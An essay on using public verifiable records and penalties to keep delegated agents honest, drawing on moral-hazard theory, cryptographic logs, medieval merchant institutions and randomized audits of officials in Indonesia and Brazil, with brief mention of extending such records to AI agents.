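# Public verifiable records as a substitute for trusting individual agents

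## The delegation problem and what a record can change

A party that delegates a task has to live with the result. Economists call this party the principal and the one that carries out the task the agent. The principal often cannot tell which agents are honest. One answer is a public verifiable record, an account of the agent's conduct that outsiders can read and check without taking the agent's word for it. If the principal attaches a penalty to misconduct shown in the record, even a dishonest agent can be worse off for misbehaving. Medieval merchants, government auditors, browser makers and the builders of blockchains have all relied on some version of this arrangement. Developers are now trying to extend it to AI agents, programs that run on language models and act for someone with little supervision.

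A landlord who lives in another city employs a manager to keep a block of flats in repair. The manager hires the plumbers, pays them and sends the landlord the bills. If the manager bills 100 for a repair that nobody made, the landlord sees an invoice and a building that still stands, just as he would after a real repair. The landlord wants sound pipes at a fair price, but the manager would also like to have the 100, and only he knows whether the repair was made. This is moral hazard, in which the principal (here, the landlord) cannot observe what the agent (the manager) does after taking the job, and the agent would gain by doing something other than what the principal wants. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traces the problem to the principal's inability to observe the agent's actions. If both sides could see those actions, they could write a contract that penalised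 the wrong ones, and the difference in interests would do no harm.

### Choosing honest agents, or making dishonesty unprofitable

The landlord can look for a trustworthy manager, or he can arrange matters so that cheating does not pay whoever the manager is.

Choosing well takes little effort when it works, but the candidate knows how honest he is and the landlord does not, and a dishonest candidate has every reason to pretend to be honest. Economists call this second kind of ignorance adverse selection. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies both terms to systems in which one language model hands subtasks to others. A supervising model usually does not see what a subordinate has read or how it reasoned, and checking all of it would use up much of what delegation saved.

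The other remedy starts from incentives. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motivation as other people but face different benefits and costs. Character still has some role, since Becker lets a person's "law-abidingness" affect the decision, but a principal who sets the costs of an offence high enough does not need to measure it.

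Paying by results is the simplest incentive. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, a mine owner cannot see whether a miner works hard. A rich find is worth 2,000 and a poor one 500, and hard work raises the chance of a rich find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage the miner slacks and the owner expects 1,000. With a bonus of 100 for a rich find, the miner works hard and the owner expects about 1,433 after paying the bonus. But a miner who works hard still has a one in three chance of a poor find and no bonus, so results are only a rough guide to effort. The landlord can learn almost nothing from results, because a pipe that nobody mended may hold for years. He needs evidence of what the manager did, and a penalty that depends on that evidence.

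### The penalty condition

Let g be what the agent gains from misconduct and F the penalty. The evidence is imperfect, so a guilty agent suffers the penalty with some probability q1, which is less than one, and an innocent agent suffers it by mistake with probability q0. An agent who cheats expects g − q1F. An agent who stays honest expects −q0F. Honesty is at least as good a choice when −q0F ≥ g − q1F, and moving the terms around gives the penalty condition:

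(q1 − q0)F ≥ g

Suppose a phantom repair is worth 100 to the manager, and that half of all phantom repairs lead to a penalty, as does one real repair in ten, perhaps because the leak came back and a tenant swore that no plumber had called. Faking a repair then raises the chance of a penalty by 0.4, so 0.4 × F must be at least 100, and F at least 250. At exactly 250, the cheat gains 100 and expects to lose 125 in penalties, for an expected net loss of 25, which is also what the honest manager expects to lose. Any larger penalty makes honesty strictly better but also increases the honest manager's expected loss.

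That loss of 25 matters when the landlord tries to hire. In their survey of the economics of enforcement, *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) note that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in useful activities. A manager who understands the terms will want 25 more in wages to cover the loss. The extra pay does not weaken the deterrent, because he receives it whether or not he cheats.

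The table keeps g at 100 and varies the quality of the evidence.

| q1 (guilty agent) | q0 (innocent agent) | Smallest F that deters | Honest agent's expected loss at that F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 250 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 500 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 125 | 12.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | none | – |

No penalty works in the last row, however large, because the agent is equally likely to be punished whether or not it misbehaves. Deterrence depends on the gap between those two probabilities.

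Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, give the same inequality in terms of the two errors a court can make. It implies that, for an agent who cares only about expected money, punishing one more innocent person weakens deterrence exactly as much as letting off one more guilty person, a result they credit to the economist Ivan Png. They tested this in two laboratory experiments in which participants chose whether to steal from one another under different error rates. Both errors led to more theft, and false punishment had the larger effect. The difference disappeared once the experimenters held the expected utility of stealing constant, so risk aversion can explain it without any particular aversion to injustice.

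In *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (2004), Henrik Lando argues that the symmetry fails when the mistake is about who committed an act rather than whether anyone did. If a court may convict me of a burglary my neighbour committed, it may do so whether or not I commit one myself, so the risk does not affect my decision. The objection has less force for records of conduct, because a record that ties each action to a named agent removes many mistakes of identity. The mistakes that remain are largely about whether the action was a breach, and those do depend on what the agent did.

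A second doubt is that penalties themselves may backfire. Rizzolli and Stanca report an experiment by Schildberg-Hörisch and Strassmair in which people stole less under a small chance of detection than under a much higher expected sanction, and only a still more severe sanction reduced theft again. The experimenters suspected that the threat had displaced people's ordinary reluctance to steal. If that is right, a weak penalty can be worse than almost none, and a principal who gives up on trust should satisfy the inequality by a wide margin.

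### Agents who own less than the penalty

A manager who owns 150 can lose at most 150, whatever the contract says. With the same probabilities as before, the expected cost of cheating is 0.4 × 150 = 60, and the phantom repair leaves him 40 better off than honesty would. Because he cannot pay more, raising the fine cannot make up for a low chance of detection, and two arguments from economic theory fail in his case. Becker showed that if offenders respond only to the expected fine, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously, because detection costs money and a larger fine costs almost nothing. Holmström's 1979 paper makes a version of the same point in a footnote, which says that an arbitrarily small chance of checking is enough if a check reveals the agent's action exactly and high penalties are available.

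The landlord then has three options. He can cut the temptation to 60 by forbidding the manager to order larger repairs alone. He can add a penalty other than money, such as prison or the loss of future work, though Polinsky and Shavell recommend exhausting a person's wealth before turning to prison, because imprisonment uses up resources and a fine only transfers money. Or he can improve the evidence until q1 − q0 reaches two thirds, so that a stake of 150 is enough. A record helps mainly with this last option. Some old evidence suggests that it is also more effective than a larger penalty. Becker cites estimates for seven felonies across American states in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the size of the punishment, though these were correlations and not experiments.

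A record of conduct also permits smaller penalties, because the principal can penalise a dangerous act before it does any harm. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of storing chemicals in a substandard tank. If the tank has a one in ten chance of rupturing and a rupture does 1,000 of damage, a penalty of 100 for using the tank deters as much as a penalty of 1,000 for the spill, assuming detection is certain in both cases. Far more owners can pay the smaller penalty, but it can be imposed only if someone can find out how the owner stored the chemicals.

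The remaining difficulty is collecting the penalty, because an agent can spend or hide his money first. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, dealt with this problem in the case of enforcement officials whom offenders might bribe. Their first method is to monitor officials and pay them enough that losing the job hurts. If a bribe is worth 100 and the chance of discovery is one in four, the job has to be worth 400 more than the official's next best one. This is expensive, but Becker and Stigler point out that the government can recover the cost through an entrance fee. An official who pays 400 on joining and earns it back over an honest career has in effect put down a deposit. However, the fee shuts out honest people who cannot raise the money, whereas the higher wage without the fee lets a poor agent stake his future income, at the principal's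 expense.

The size of the forfeit also matters. If any breach costs the whole deposit, an agent who has already committed a small breach has nothing further to lose from a large one. The remedy, which Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence, is to make penalties rise with the harm, even though this means penalising lesser offences less heavily than one could.

### Which facts belong in the record

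Holmström showed in 1979 that an additional signal can improve a contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that the outcome does not already provide. Any such signal has some value, however noisy, if it costs nothing to collect.

Holmström's example is a repairman whose pay rises with the time a machine keeps running. If nobody can tell why the machine stopped, the contract has to penalize him for bad luck as well as bad work. If an inspection shows that the failed part was outside his control, the owner can pay him more in that case and get the same effort at less cost. A burglary policy illustrates the opposite case, and Holmström used it again in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). If good locks make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes once inside, the insurer should charge the householder a fixed sum for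 each break-in, regardless of the size of the loss, because the insurer can't learn anything about the locks from how much was taken.

The penalty condition has the same implication. If a type of entry appears equally often after honest and dishonest conduct, q1 equals q0 for any penalty based on it, and the penalty punishes without deterring dishonesty. The landlord therefore gains little from a thousand photographs of the lobby, and more from a plumber's own receipt for each job.

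Holmström's theorem concerns a single kind of effort and a signal that both parties observe. His Nobel lecture is largely about agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Wells Fargo, an American bank, judged its branch managers daily on how many products they sold, and some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The bank paid $185 million in penalties. Holmström concludes that strong incentives on the measured part of a job can be worse than weak ones, because agents put less effort into the rest. A principal who penalises recorded misconduct should expect some misconduct to move to activities the record doesn't cover.

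### Signatures, hashes and the missing entry

Suppose the landlord now requires the manager to post every repair on a page that the tenants can read. The first worry is that the manager will change an entry once someone starts asking questions, a problem that cryptography handles rather well.

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one comma produces a very different one. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way of finding two texts that share a hash, so a person who kept only the hash can later tell whether a text is the original.

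A digital signature uses two linked keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that they share. The signer computes the signature from the text and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it against the text. The check fails if even one character of the text has changed. A valid signature is strong evidence that someone holding the private key signed those exact words. The words may still be false, and that person may have stolen the key.

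A hash chain also protects the order of the entries. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so entry 12 contains the hash of entry 11, and so on back to the start. If the manager alters entry 3, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 4. He can correct entry 4, but that changes its hash too, so he has to recompute every later entry. Nothing stops him from doing this if he holds the only copy, so outsiders need to keep recent hashes to detect it. If a tenant wrote down last month's final hash, for example, the rewritten chain will not reproduce it, and the tenant has proof of the change.

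These tools give a record integrity, meaning that entries have not changed since they were written. They do not guarantee completeness, meaning that every relevant action has an entry. If a manager sells the building's spare boiler and posts nothing, every signature in the chain is still valid and every hash still matches. Numbering the entries does not reveal the omission, because only posted entries get numbers. Outsiders who already have an entry's hash can detect its removal, but they cannot detect from the record that an entry was never written. There are now formal proofs that no reader can infer completeness from an agent's own log.

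Omissions lower q1, the chance of punishing a guilty manager. If the manager can keep four out of five acts of misconduct off the record, and the landlord has no other evidence, q1 falls from 0.5 to 0.1. That equals the chance of punishing an innocent manager, so no deposit, however large, will deter misconduct. The usual remedy is a second writer outside the manager's control who records the same events independently. The plumber could post his own account of each job, and a reader could look for repairs that appear on only one list.

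### The principal's side of the bargain

So far q1, q0 and F have looked like settings on a machine. People choose them, and the principal is one of those people.

The landlord has to be willing to punish the manager. Suppose he discovers the phantom repair in December, when the heating is failing and no other manager is free. The 100 is already gone, and dismissing the manager would cost far more than forgiving him. A manager who foresees this will take the threat less seriously, and he acts on his own estimate of q1. Very large penalties can make things worse because, as Becker remarks, judges and juries may be reluctant to convict.

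The landlord also has to refrain from punishing falsely, which is harder to promise if he profits from it. If he keeps any deposit that the manager forfeits, he gains 250 from each false accusation. Once the manager believes that the landlord will seize the deposit at the end of the year regardless, q1 and q0 are both 1, so the gap between them is zero and the manager might as well take the 100. The same danger arises with anyone who earns a reward for each conviction. The second method in Becker and Stigler gives enforcers a share of the compensation that victims claim, which encourages them to look for offences but also to invent them. Making enforcers pay the defendant's costs when a claim fails discourages invented claims.

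Reputation supplies some of the missing commitment. Holmström's 1979 paper observes that firms often judge employees on information the employees never see, and suggests that firms honor these unwritten agreements because they need to keep hiring. This works better when future employees can find out how the firm behaved. A record that outsiders can read exposes both a landlord who ignores clear misconduct and one who confiscates deposits without cause. A landlord can go further and hand the decision to someone else. For example, an arbitrator could judge the dispute while a bank holds the money and pays it out as the arbitrator decides.

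Each such arrangement raises the same four questions: who writes the record, who reads it, who judges whether an entry amounts to misconduct, and who imposes the penalty. In the block of flats, the manager and the plumber write the record, the tenants read it, the arbitrator judges the entries, and the bank imposes the penalty. The landlord no longer has to trust the manager, but he does have to trust that the plumber has not made a private deal with the manager, that at least one tenant bothers to read the record, that the arbitrator can tell a returning leak from a repair that never happened, and that the bank will pay.

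## Medieval merchants, their overseas agents and the fair courts

An eleventh-century merchant who sent pepper from Egypt to Sicily relied on an agent in Palermo who could run off with the goods, report a lower price than he had received, or neglect the work. From Egypt, the merchant could not easily tell a dishonest report from a bad season. Economists have offered two well-known accounts of how medieval traders coped. In both, merchants punish cheating without police by refusing to deal with anyone known to have cheated. They learn who has cheated from private letters in one account and from a judge's list in the other. Critics of both accounts reply that ordinary courts, backed by rulers, did much of the enforcement.

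### The Maghribi traders

*Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Greif, 1989) is about the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean. Their letters survive because members of a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, kept old papers that might bear the name of God. Greif argues that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents abroad, shared news of how agents behaved, and collectively refused to employ an agent who had cheated any of them.

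Suppose an agent can gain 100 by cheating on a voyage. He can always expect ten more voyages in his career, but any one merchant will need him for only two of them before trade shifts elsewhere. Like Becker and Stigler's overpaid official, he gives up the premium over his next best job on each voyage he loses. If only the merchant he cheated refuses him, he loses at most two voyages, so the premium must be at least 50 to deter him. If every merchant refuses him, he loses all ten, and a premium of 10 is enough.

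Collective refusal also works when the cheated merchant would never have hired the agent again. If the merchant is about to retire, he can't keep the agent honest by promising future wages, but the agent still stands to lose future work with everyone else. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012), a later defence of the theory, gives the example of Khallūf ben Mūsā, an agent in Palermo who sold another trader's pepper cheaply and afterwards got a better price for his own. Khallūf shared the gain with the other trader, although he had no legal duty to do so and was already planning to do less business with him.

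In Greif's model, a merchant turns away a capable agent who has cheated others, even if he has lost nothing himself, because he would have to pay that agent more to stay honest. Everyone else already shuns the agent, so if he cheats again he loses only the two voyages this merchant can offer. He therefore needs a premium of 50, while an agent in good standing needs 10. The merchant refuses him even though all agents in the model are equally inclined to cheat, so past cheating is no sign of bad character, and nobody punishes a merchant who hires a known cheat.

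The argument depends on what merchants expect of one another. If they all expect only the injured merchant to respond, a cheat has as much to lose with his next employer as any other agent has, so that employer has no reason to refuse him. Greif calls this expectation individualistic and attributes it to the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa. He calls the expectation that all merchants will refuse a cheat collectivist and attributes it to the Maghribis. Refusing a cheat also has to cost little. In the example, a merchant saves 40 on each of two voyages by avoiding the cheat. If finding another agent cost more than 80, the merchant would hire the cheat anyway, and an agent who foresaw this would worry less about being caught.

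Many Maghribi agents also risked losing their own capital if they cheated. By Greif's count, 71 per cent of the traders who appear repeatedly in the letters acted as both merchants and agents, against 21 per cent in mid-twelfth-century Genoa. A trader who did both had entrusted his own money to other people, who could withhold it if they heard that he had cheated, so it served as an informal deposit.

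The traders' letters served as the record in this arrangement. About 15 per cent of their content concerns the behaviour of other traders, according to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif cites. But the letters contained accusations as well as facts. When word spread that Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, had embezzled a Maghribi's money, he complained that nobody had ever suffered such repudiation. Goldberg concludes that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his circle of associates. If he was innocent, he still suffered much of the penalty, and gossip gave him no procedure for removing the accusation from the record.

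### A judge who keeps a list

Letters can keep a few hundred connected traders informed. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked what could serve the same purpose among strangers, such as the merchants from across Europe who traded at the Champagne fairs in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. These merchants often brought only samples and promised to deliver the rest later, which gave them a chance to cheat.

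In their model, a trade earns each side 1 if both are honest. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses more than the cheater gains. If both cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade, both get 0. If everyone knew how everyone else had behaved, traders would need no judge. Each could refuse to trade with anyone who had misbehaved in the previous round, and sufficiently patient traders would stay honest even if they never met the same person twice. But if nobody knew anything about a new partner's past, and no two traders met again, every trader would cheat every time.

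The judge, whom they call the law merchant, supplies the missing information. Each round runs as follows:

1. Before trading, either trader may pay Q to ask the judge whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, and each chooses to be honest or to cheat.
3. A victim may sue at a cost of C, but only if he made the enquiry in the first step.
4. The judge, who at this stage of the argument never errs or lies, awards the victim damages of J.
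5. The cheat pays or refuses, and nobody can force him. Paying costs him f(J), which is at least J, because some wealth is lost when it moves between distant places.
6. If he refuses, the judge enters the unpaid judgment on the list for good.

A trader with a clean record makes the enquiry. He trades honestly if his partner has also enquired and has a clean record, and otherwise refuses to trade. If a trader is cheated, he sues, and the trader who cheated him pays. Milgrom and colleagues work backwards from the last step to find out when nobody gains by departing from this behaviour.

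A cheat who pays can go on earning 1 − Q on every later trade. Let δ be the value today of 1 earned on the next trade, which is close to one if trades come often and traders are patient. All later trades together are then worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ), and the cheat pays only if f(J) is no more than that. The victim's loss is already behind him, so he sues if J is at least C. Cheating and then paying brings an extra α − 1 and costs f(J), so honesty requires f(J) ≥ α − 1. This is the penalty condition again, with evidence so good that every cheat pays and no innocent trader does. Enquiring is worthwhile if Q is less than 1, which the other conditions already ensure. Together they give:

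(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C)

The left-hand side is the maximum penalty. Just as the landlord could take no more from his manager than the manager owned, the judge can take no more from a cheat than future trade is worth to the cheat.

The table shows how little room there can be. It assumes that a victim receives half of what the cheat gives up and the rest is lost on the way. The first and last rows use sample values from Milgrom and colleagues, and the others change one value from the first row.

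| Payoff from cheating, α | Enquiry, Q | Suit, C | Patience, δ | Least the judgment must cost the cheat | Most he would pay | Does honesty hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | just |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.17 | no |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 | 2 | no |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 3.2 | yes |
| 7 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.9 | 6 | 6 | just |

In the first row, a judgment that costs the cheat 2 brings the victim 1, which covers the cost of his suit but none of his loss. He still sues, and that is enough to deter cheating. In the second row, traders are less patient, so a cheat would rather leave the trade than pay. In the third, suing is so expensive that damages large enough to make it worthwhile would also drive the cheat out of the trade. In the last row, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade and an enquiry uses up a third of an honest trader's profit, yet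 traders still stay honest if they are patient enough.

### Why unpaid judgments are enough

Without a judge, a trader would have to learn what his partner did in the last trade and whether it was justified. A merchant who refused to deal may have been cheating or punishing a cheat, and the trader would need to know about the trade before that to tell which. Milgrom and colleagues cite a proof that traders in this game need at least two rounds of history about each partner. To get that history, a trader would have to find and question the partner's previous partners, some of whom would lie.

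The judge does this work once, at the trial, and then records only whether a trader has an unpaid judgment. A cheat who has paid his judgment has already been punished, so the judge can leave out his history without weakening deterrence. Abūn ben Sadaqa had no such way to restore his standing. If the system works perfectly, nobody cheats and the list is empty, but the traders still pay Q to consult it. That is their only cost, because the threat of lawsuits and damages deters cheating without anyone having to sue.

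The arrangement also deals with missing entries, which a manager's own log could not do. The victim starts the process that leads to an entry because he expects to be paid. Enquiries benefit all traders, so each would otherwise be tempted to leave them to others. But a trader who skips the enquiry cannot sue, and his partners know that.

No source describes merchants at the fairs paying for an enquiry before each deal, and Milgrom and colleagues accept that the fairs did not require it. They argue that controlling entry had the same effect. A merchant had to be in good standing to enter, so anyone he met inside could assume that he had paid any judgments against him. This control covered only one fair at a time, so a merchant could cheat at a smaller fair and return to Champagne with his rights intact. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, since their model has no way for news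 to travel between trading centres. A merchant could perhaps also return to the same fair under a new name.

### A judge who takes bribes

Everything so far assumes an honest judge. Milgrom and colleagues next consider one who threatens to report a false unpaid judgment against an honest trader unless the trader pays him. The trader cannot warn others, but he still refuses because he expects that anyone who pays once will face the same demand every time. He loses one trade by refusing, since he stays away from the judge that day. The judge loses a fee and gains nothing, so he has no reason to make the threat.

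But the trader has another option, which is to pay the bribe, cheat his next partner and never come back. This brings him α − Q, less the bribe, while refusing preserves future trade worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ). For him to refuse even a very small bribe, the following must hold:

α ≤ Q + (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ)

This condition is stricter than the one for honest trade, so a dishonest judge can exploit an arrangement that only just keeps traders honest. In the first row of the table, the right-hand side is 2.5 and cheating earns 3, so a trader would pay any bribe below 0.5, cheat and leave. If the enquiry costs only 0.2, the right-hand side rises to 3.4 and extortion fails. The sample values in the last row do not meet the condition.

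Milgrom and colleagues think bribes to hide a true entry are probably the hardest kind of corruption to deter, and they don't solve the problem. A trader with an unpaid judgment could earn α − Q by cheating once more if the judge concealed his record, and he could offer the judge a share. The next victim pays for his enquiry, receives a false answer, and cannot tell anyone. The judge can alter the list without leaving a trace, just as a manager can if he holds the only copy of his hash chain.

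### The courts at the Champagne fairs

Milgrom and colleagues wrote that merchants developed their law "without the benefit of state enforcement of contracts". Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found a good deal of state enforcement in the historical evidence. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts, and foreign merchants could bring cases at most levels. By the 1170s the counts were also appointing officials called fair-wardens. By the 1220s the wardens were holding a court throughout each fair, where merchants registered contracts and creditors complained of unpaid debts. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people.

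Merchants had other public courts to choose from. In 1278 a Florentine appeared before the mayor's court at Provins, one of the four fair towns, to declare that he and his associates had received payment of a debt from the fair. The church also held courts. A priory had jurisdiction over Provins for the first seven days of the autumn fair, and Edwards and Ogilvie report in an earlier version of their article that the priory's court had enough business to sit until midnight on the seventh day. They argue that rivalry between the courts gave each a reason to judge fairly.

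Milgrom and colleagues built their model for the remaining case, the merchant who cheats and goes home. The counts tried to exert power beyond their borders. In 1242–3, after men from Piacenza had kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs, the count threatened to ban every Piacenzan merchant until the victims received compensation. In the 1280s the wardens similarly threatened all the citizens of Artois because a toll-keeper there had imprisoned a merchant from Ypres. The penalty in the model is also exclusion from trade, but here the authorities threatened whole communities with it. Both cases concern violence or arrest on the road, not broken contracts. By the 1270s the wardens were also claiming a mandate to enforce fair contracts everywhere, though they may not have been able to exercise it.

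Edwards and Ogilvie reject a second private explanation, from Greif's later work. Greif argued that a merchant's home court would give justice to foreigners because the foreigners' own court would otherwise seize the goods of the merchant's neighbours. Edwards and Ogilvie conclude that neither private judges nor such reprisals enforced contracts in Champagne.

Milgrom and colleagues allowed for some public power. They say that the judge could be a local official, that a lord could appoint him, and that the authorities jailed merchants they caught cheating at the fair. But a court that can confiscate property and imprison people is very different from a judge whose only means of enforcement is a list, so their account is wrong as a description of Champagne.

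### The dispute over the Maghribi letters

The argument about the Maghribis is more evenly balanced. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) claimed that none of Greif's examples showed a coalition at work, and that the traders used formal law and did business with outsiders. In the version they later published, they accept that some traders belonged to a network of trusted associates who helped enforce agreements. But they say this network was not exclusive and had no clear membership, and that the traders combined it with lawsuits, much as European merchants did.

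Greif replies that he never denied that the Maghribis went to court. Courts registered agreements, settled debts and made misconduct public, all of which would help a system based on reputation. He asks whether a court could stop an agent in another country from cheating, and he defends each of his examples on that basis. Edwards and Ogilvie had read the case of Abūn ben Sadaqa as involving an accusation in a court of law. Greif points out that the word in the letter is *majlis*, which could mean any hall where people gathered.

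The case of Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, an agent in Tunisia, is stronger evidence. Around 1040 a merchant in Fustat accused him of keeping the proceeds of a sale. Yaḥyā wrote that people turned hostile and that those who owed him money conspired to withhold it. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the withheld money belonged to his father's estate, and that the case shows a legal system able to enforce agency agreements. But the accuser had already appealed to the court several times without success, and in a further appeal he threatened to make Yaḥyā's conduct known to Jewish communities in east and west. He would hardly have needed that threat if the courts were effective, though he evidently still saw some use in appealing to them.

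Greif also finds at most four lawsuits between Maghribis over the conduct of an agent or partner in all the references his critics give, and their footnotes cite one of those lawsuits 13 times. Of 745 documents in the main published collection, at most six are court papers about trade disputes. The references mention six to ten Muslim agents or partners, while the letters mention at least 550 Maghribi ones. In Genoa in 1190–92, by contrast, a third of the people in long-distance trade were foreigners or came from nearby towns.

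Edwards and Ogilvie object that the collection under-represents lawsuits, because Muslim courts used Arabic script and the custom was to preserve papers written in Hebrew characters. Greif answers that people deposited many Arabic papers too, including many legal ones about property and debts. It is therefore unlikely that many agency lawsuits are missing from the collection. The low count still doesn't show how effective the courts were, because, as Greif accepts, lawsuits may be rare either where courts are useless or where they are so effective that nobody cheats.

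The Jewish court would have done little to deter an agent from cheating. According to Greif, it awarded no damages, charged no interest on late payment and had trouble finding agents who had moved away. In 1085 a merchant in Alexandria appointed someone to sue a former partner in Fustat who had avoided him for about ten years without sending accounts or money.

Both sides now agree that reputation among a wider circle of traders put pressure on agents. They still disagree about how closed the circle was and how much it differed from merchant networks in Europe. Greif has the stronger case that traders with no stake in a dispute punished an accused cheat, though his evidence is only a few letters.

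### The history and the model

The conditions that Milgrom and colleagues derived are still correct, because they follow from the assumptions and not from what happened in Champagne. Under those conditions, a list of unpaid judgments can keep strangers honest even if nobody can seize a cheat's goods. But the historical criticism removes the main evidence that a large market ever ran that way. The remaining support for relying on exclusion alone is the theorem and, on Greif's reading, a community of traders connected by marriage, religion and regular letters.

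Public courts also raise the maximum penalty in the model, because wardens who can reach a merchant's goods can take more from him than his future trade is worth. Even an impatient trader may then stay honest. Traders could also save the cost of checking every partner's record. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that this saving was the main contribution of state enforcement when it replaced private judges. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, merchants in Champagne already had that benefit in the thirteenth century, at least against partners whose goods were still at the fair. Exclusion was still useful against a partner who had taken his goods home, if whoever controlled entry to the next fair knew his name.

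## Published audits of local officials

Modern governments have chosen at random which local officials to audit, or when, making it possible to compare how officials behave with and without an audit. The surviving letters and court papers of medieval merchants don't allow a similar comparison, because they can't show how the merchants would have behaved without a reputation to lose. An auditor from the central government creates a second record by checking an official's accounts against what suppliers delivered and workers built. If the government publishes the findings, voters and prosecutors can act on them.

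### Digging up roads in Java

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) reports on his experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget, and an elected team bought the materials and hired the workers. The team had to explain its spending to an open village meeting before receiving the next instalment, so every village already had a public record, but the team wrote it. A supplier could sign for more gravel than he delivered, or the team could bill the project for work that neighbours had done for nothing.

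To measure the theft, Olken compared each team's final report with an independent estimate of what the road had cost. Engineers dug ten 40-centimetre-square holes in each finished road and measured the layers. Surveyors collected prices from suppliers and recent buyers, and asked workers what they had earned. Because some sand always blows off the truck, Olken also built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears when nobody steals any. On average, about 24 per cent of the reported spending was missing. The reported prices were accurate, and the whole gap came from inflated quantities, which are much harder to check.

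The government's audit agency normally visited about 4 per cent of these projects. Olken chose 283 villages at random by subdistrict, and officials there learned before construction that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. The other 325 villages kept the usual 4 per cent chance. The missing share was 27.7 per cent in those villages and 19.2 per cent in villages that expected an audit. The difference of 8.5 percentage points has a standard error of 4.4, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to about 17 points. Including culverts and retaining walls raises the estimate to 9.1 points, with a standard error of 4.3. One of Olken's alternative calculations for the road alone gives 4.8 points, which is not statistically significant.

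The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce theft. Auditors visited some villages during construction and the rest only after the engineers had taken their measurements, yet the reduction was similar in both groups. Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors' scores broadly agreed with those of Olken's engineers, so they were not simply taking bribes for good reports. Olken puts more weight on the quality of their evidence than on bribery. The auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of villages, but most of it was paperwork. Half the villages had not kept their expenditure ledger properly, and 17 per cent lacked some receipts. Bad paperwork tended to accompany theft, but a missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement does not prove that nobody delivered them, and few if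 any of the findings could have supported a prosecution. The penalty condition depends on the chance of punishment, which was much lower than the 100 per cent chance of inspection. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose from exposure, and in their villages an expected audit reduced the missing share to about 6 per cent.

### Asking the villagers to check

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. Only 30 to 50 people usually came to the meetings, mostly members of the village elite, because Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation. In a third of the villages he distributed 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In another third he sent the same invitations with an anonymous comment form attached, and a member of his staff read a summary of the replies aloud.

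The invitations brought in about 15 more people per meeting, but the missing share fell by only 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.5. Adding the comment forms gave almost the same result, and neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The average combines different results for wages and materials. Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points, depending on the calculation, but had no effect on missing materials spending, which made up most of the cost. A labourer who learns that the team billed for his unpaid work can demand the money, but thicker gravel benefits everyone who uses the road, so each villager can leave it to someone else to complain. Olken considers ignorance a less likely explanation, since villagers' suspicions were somewhat related to overpriced materials and almost unrelated to missing wages. The law merchant's rules avoided free-riding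 because a trader who skipped the enquiry could not sue.

The comment forms worked only when village officials did not control who received them. When schools sent them home with children, the missing share fell by about 5 to 9 percentage points, though some of these estimates are not statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, the missing share did not fall, and the returned comments were more favourable even though more money was missing. The heads had apparently given the forms to people who already supported the project.

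### Brazilian voters and the audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by public lottery. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each one for about ten days, then posted a summary of their findings online and gave it to the media. It sent the full reports to prosecutors. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compares first-term mayors whose audit reports came out before the municipal elections of October 2004 with those whose reports came out afterward. It covers 373 mayors who were eligible to stand again, 205 with reports released before the election and 168 with reports released after it.

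Ferraz and Finan measured corruption by counting cases of rigged procurement, diverted funds and inflated invoices. In one town in Bahia, the government paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million. The contractor had no construction experience and gave the mayor and his family an apartment. Auditors reported at least one violation in 73 per cent of the municipalities. Mayors with an election ahead had more reason to bribe the auditors, but the number of violations the auditors found did not differ significantly before and after the election.

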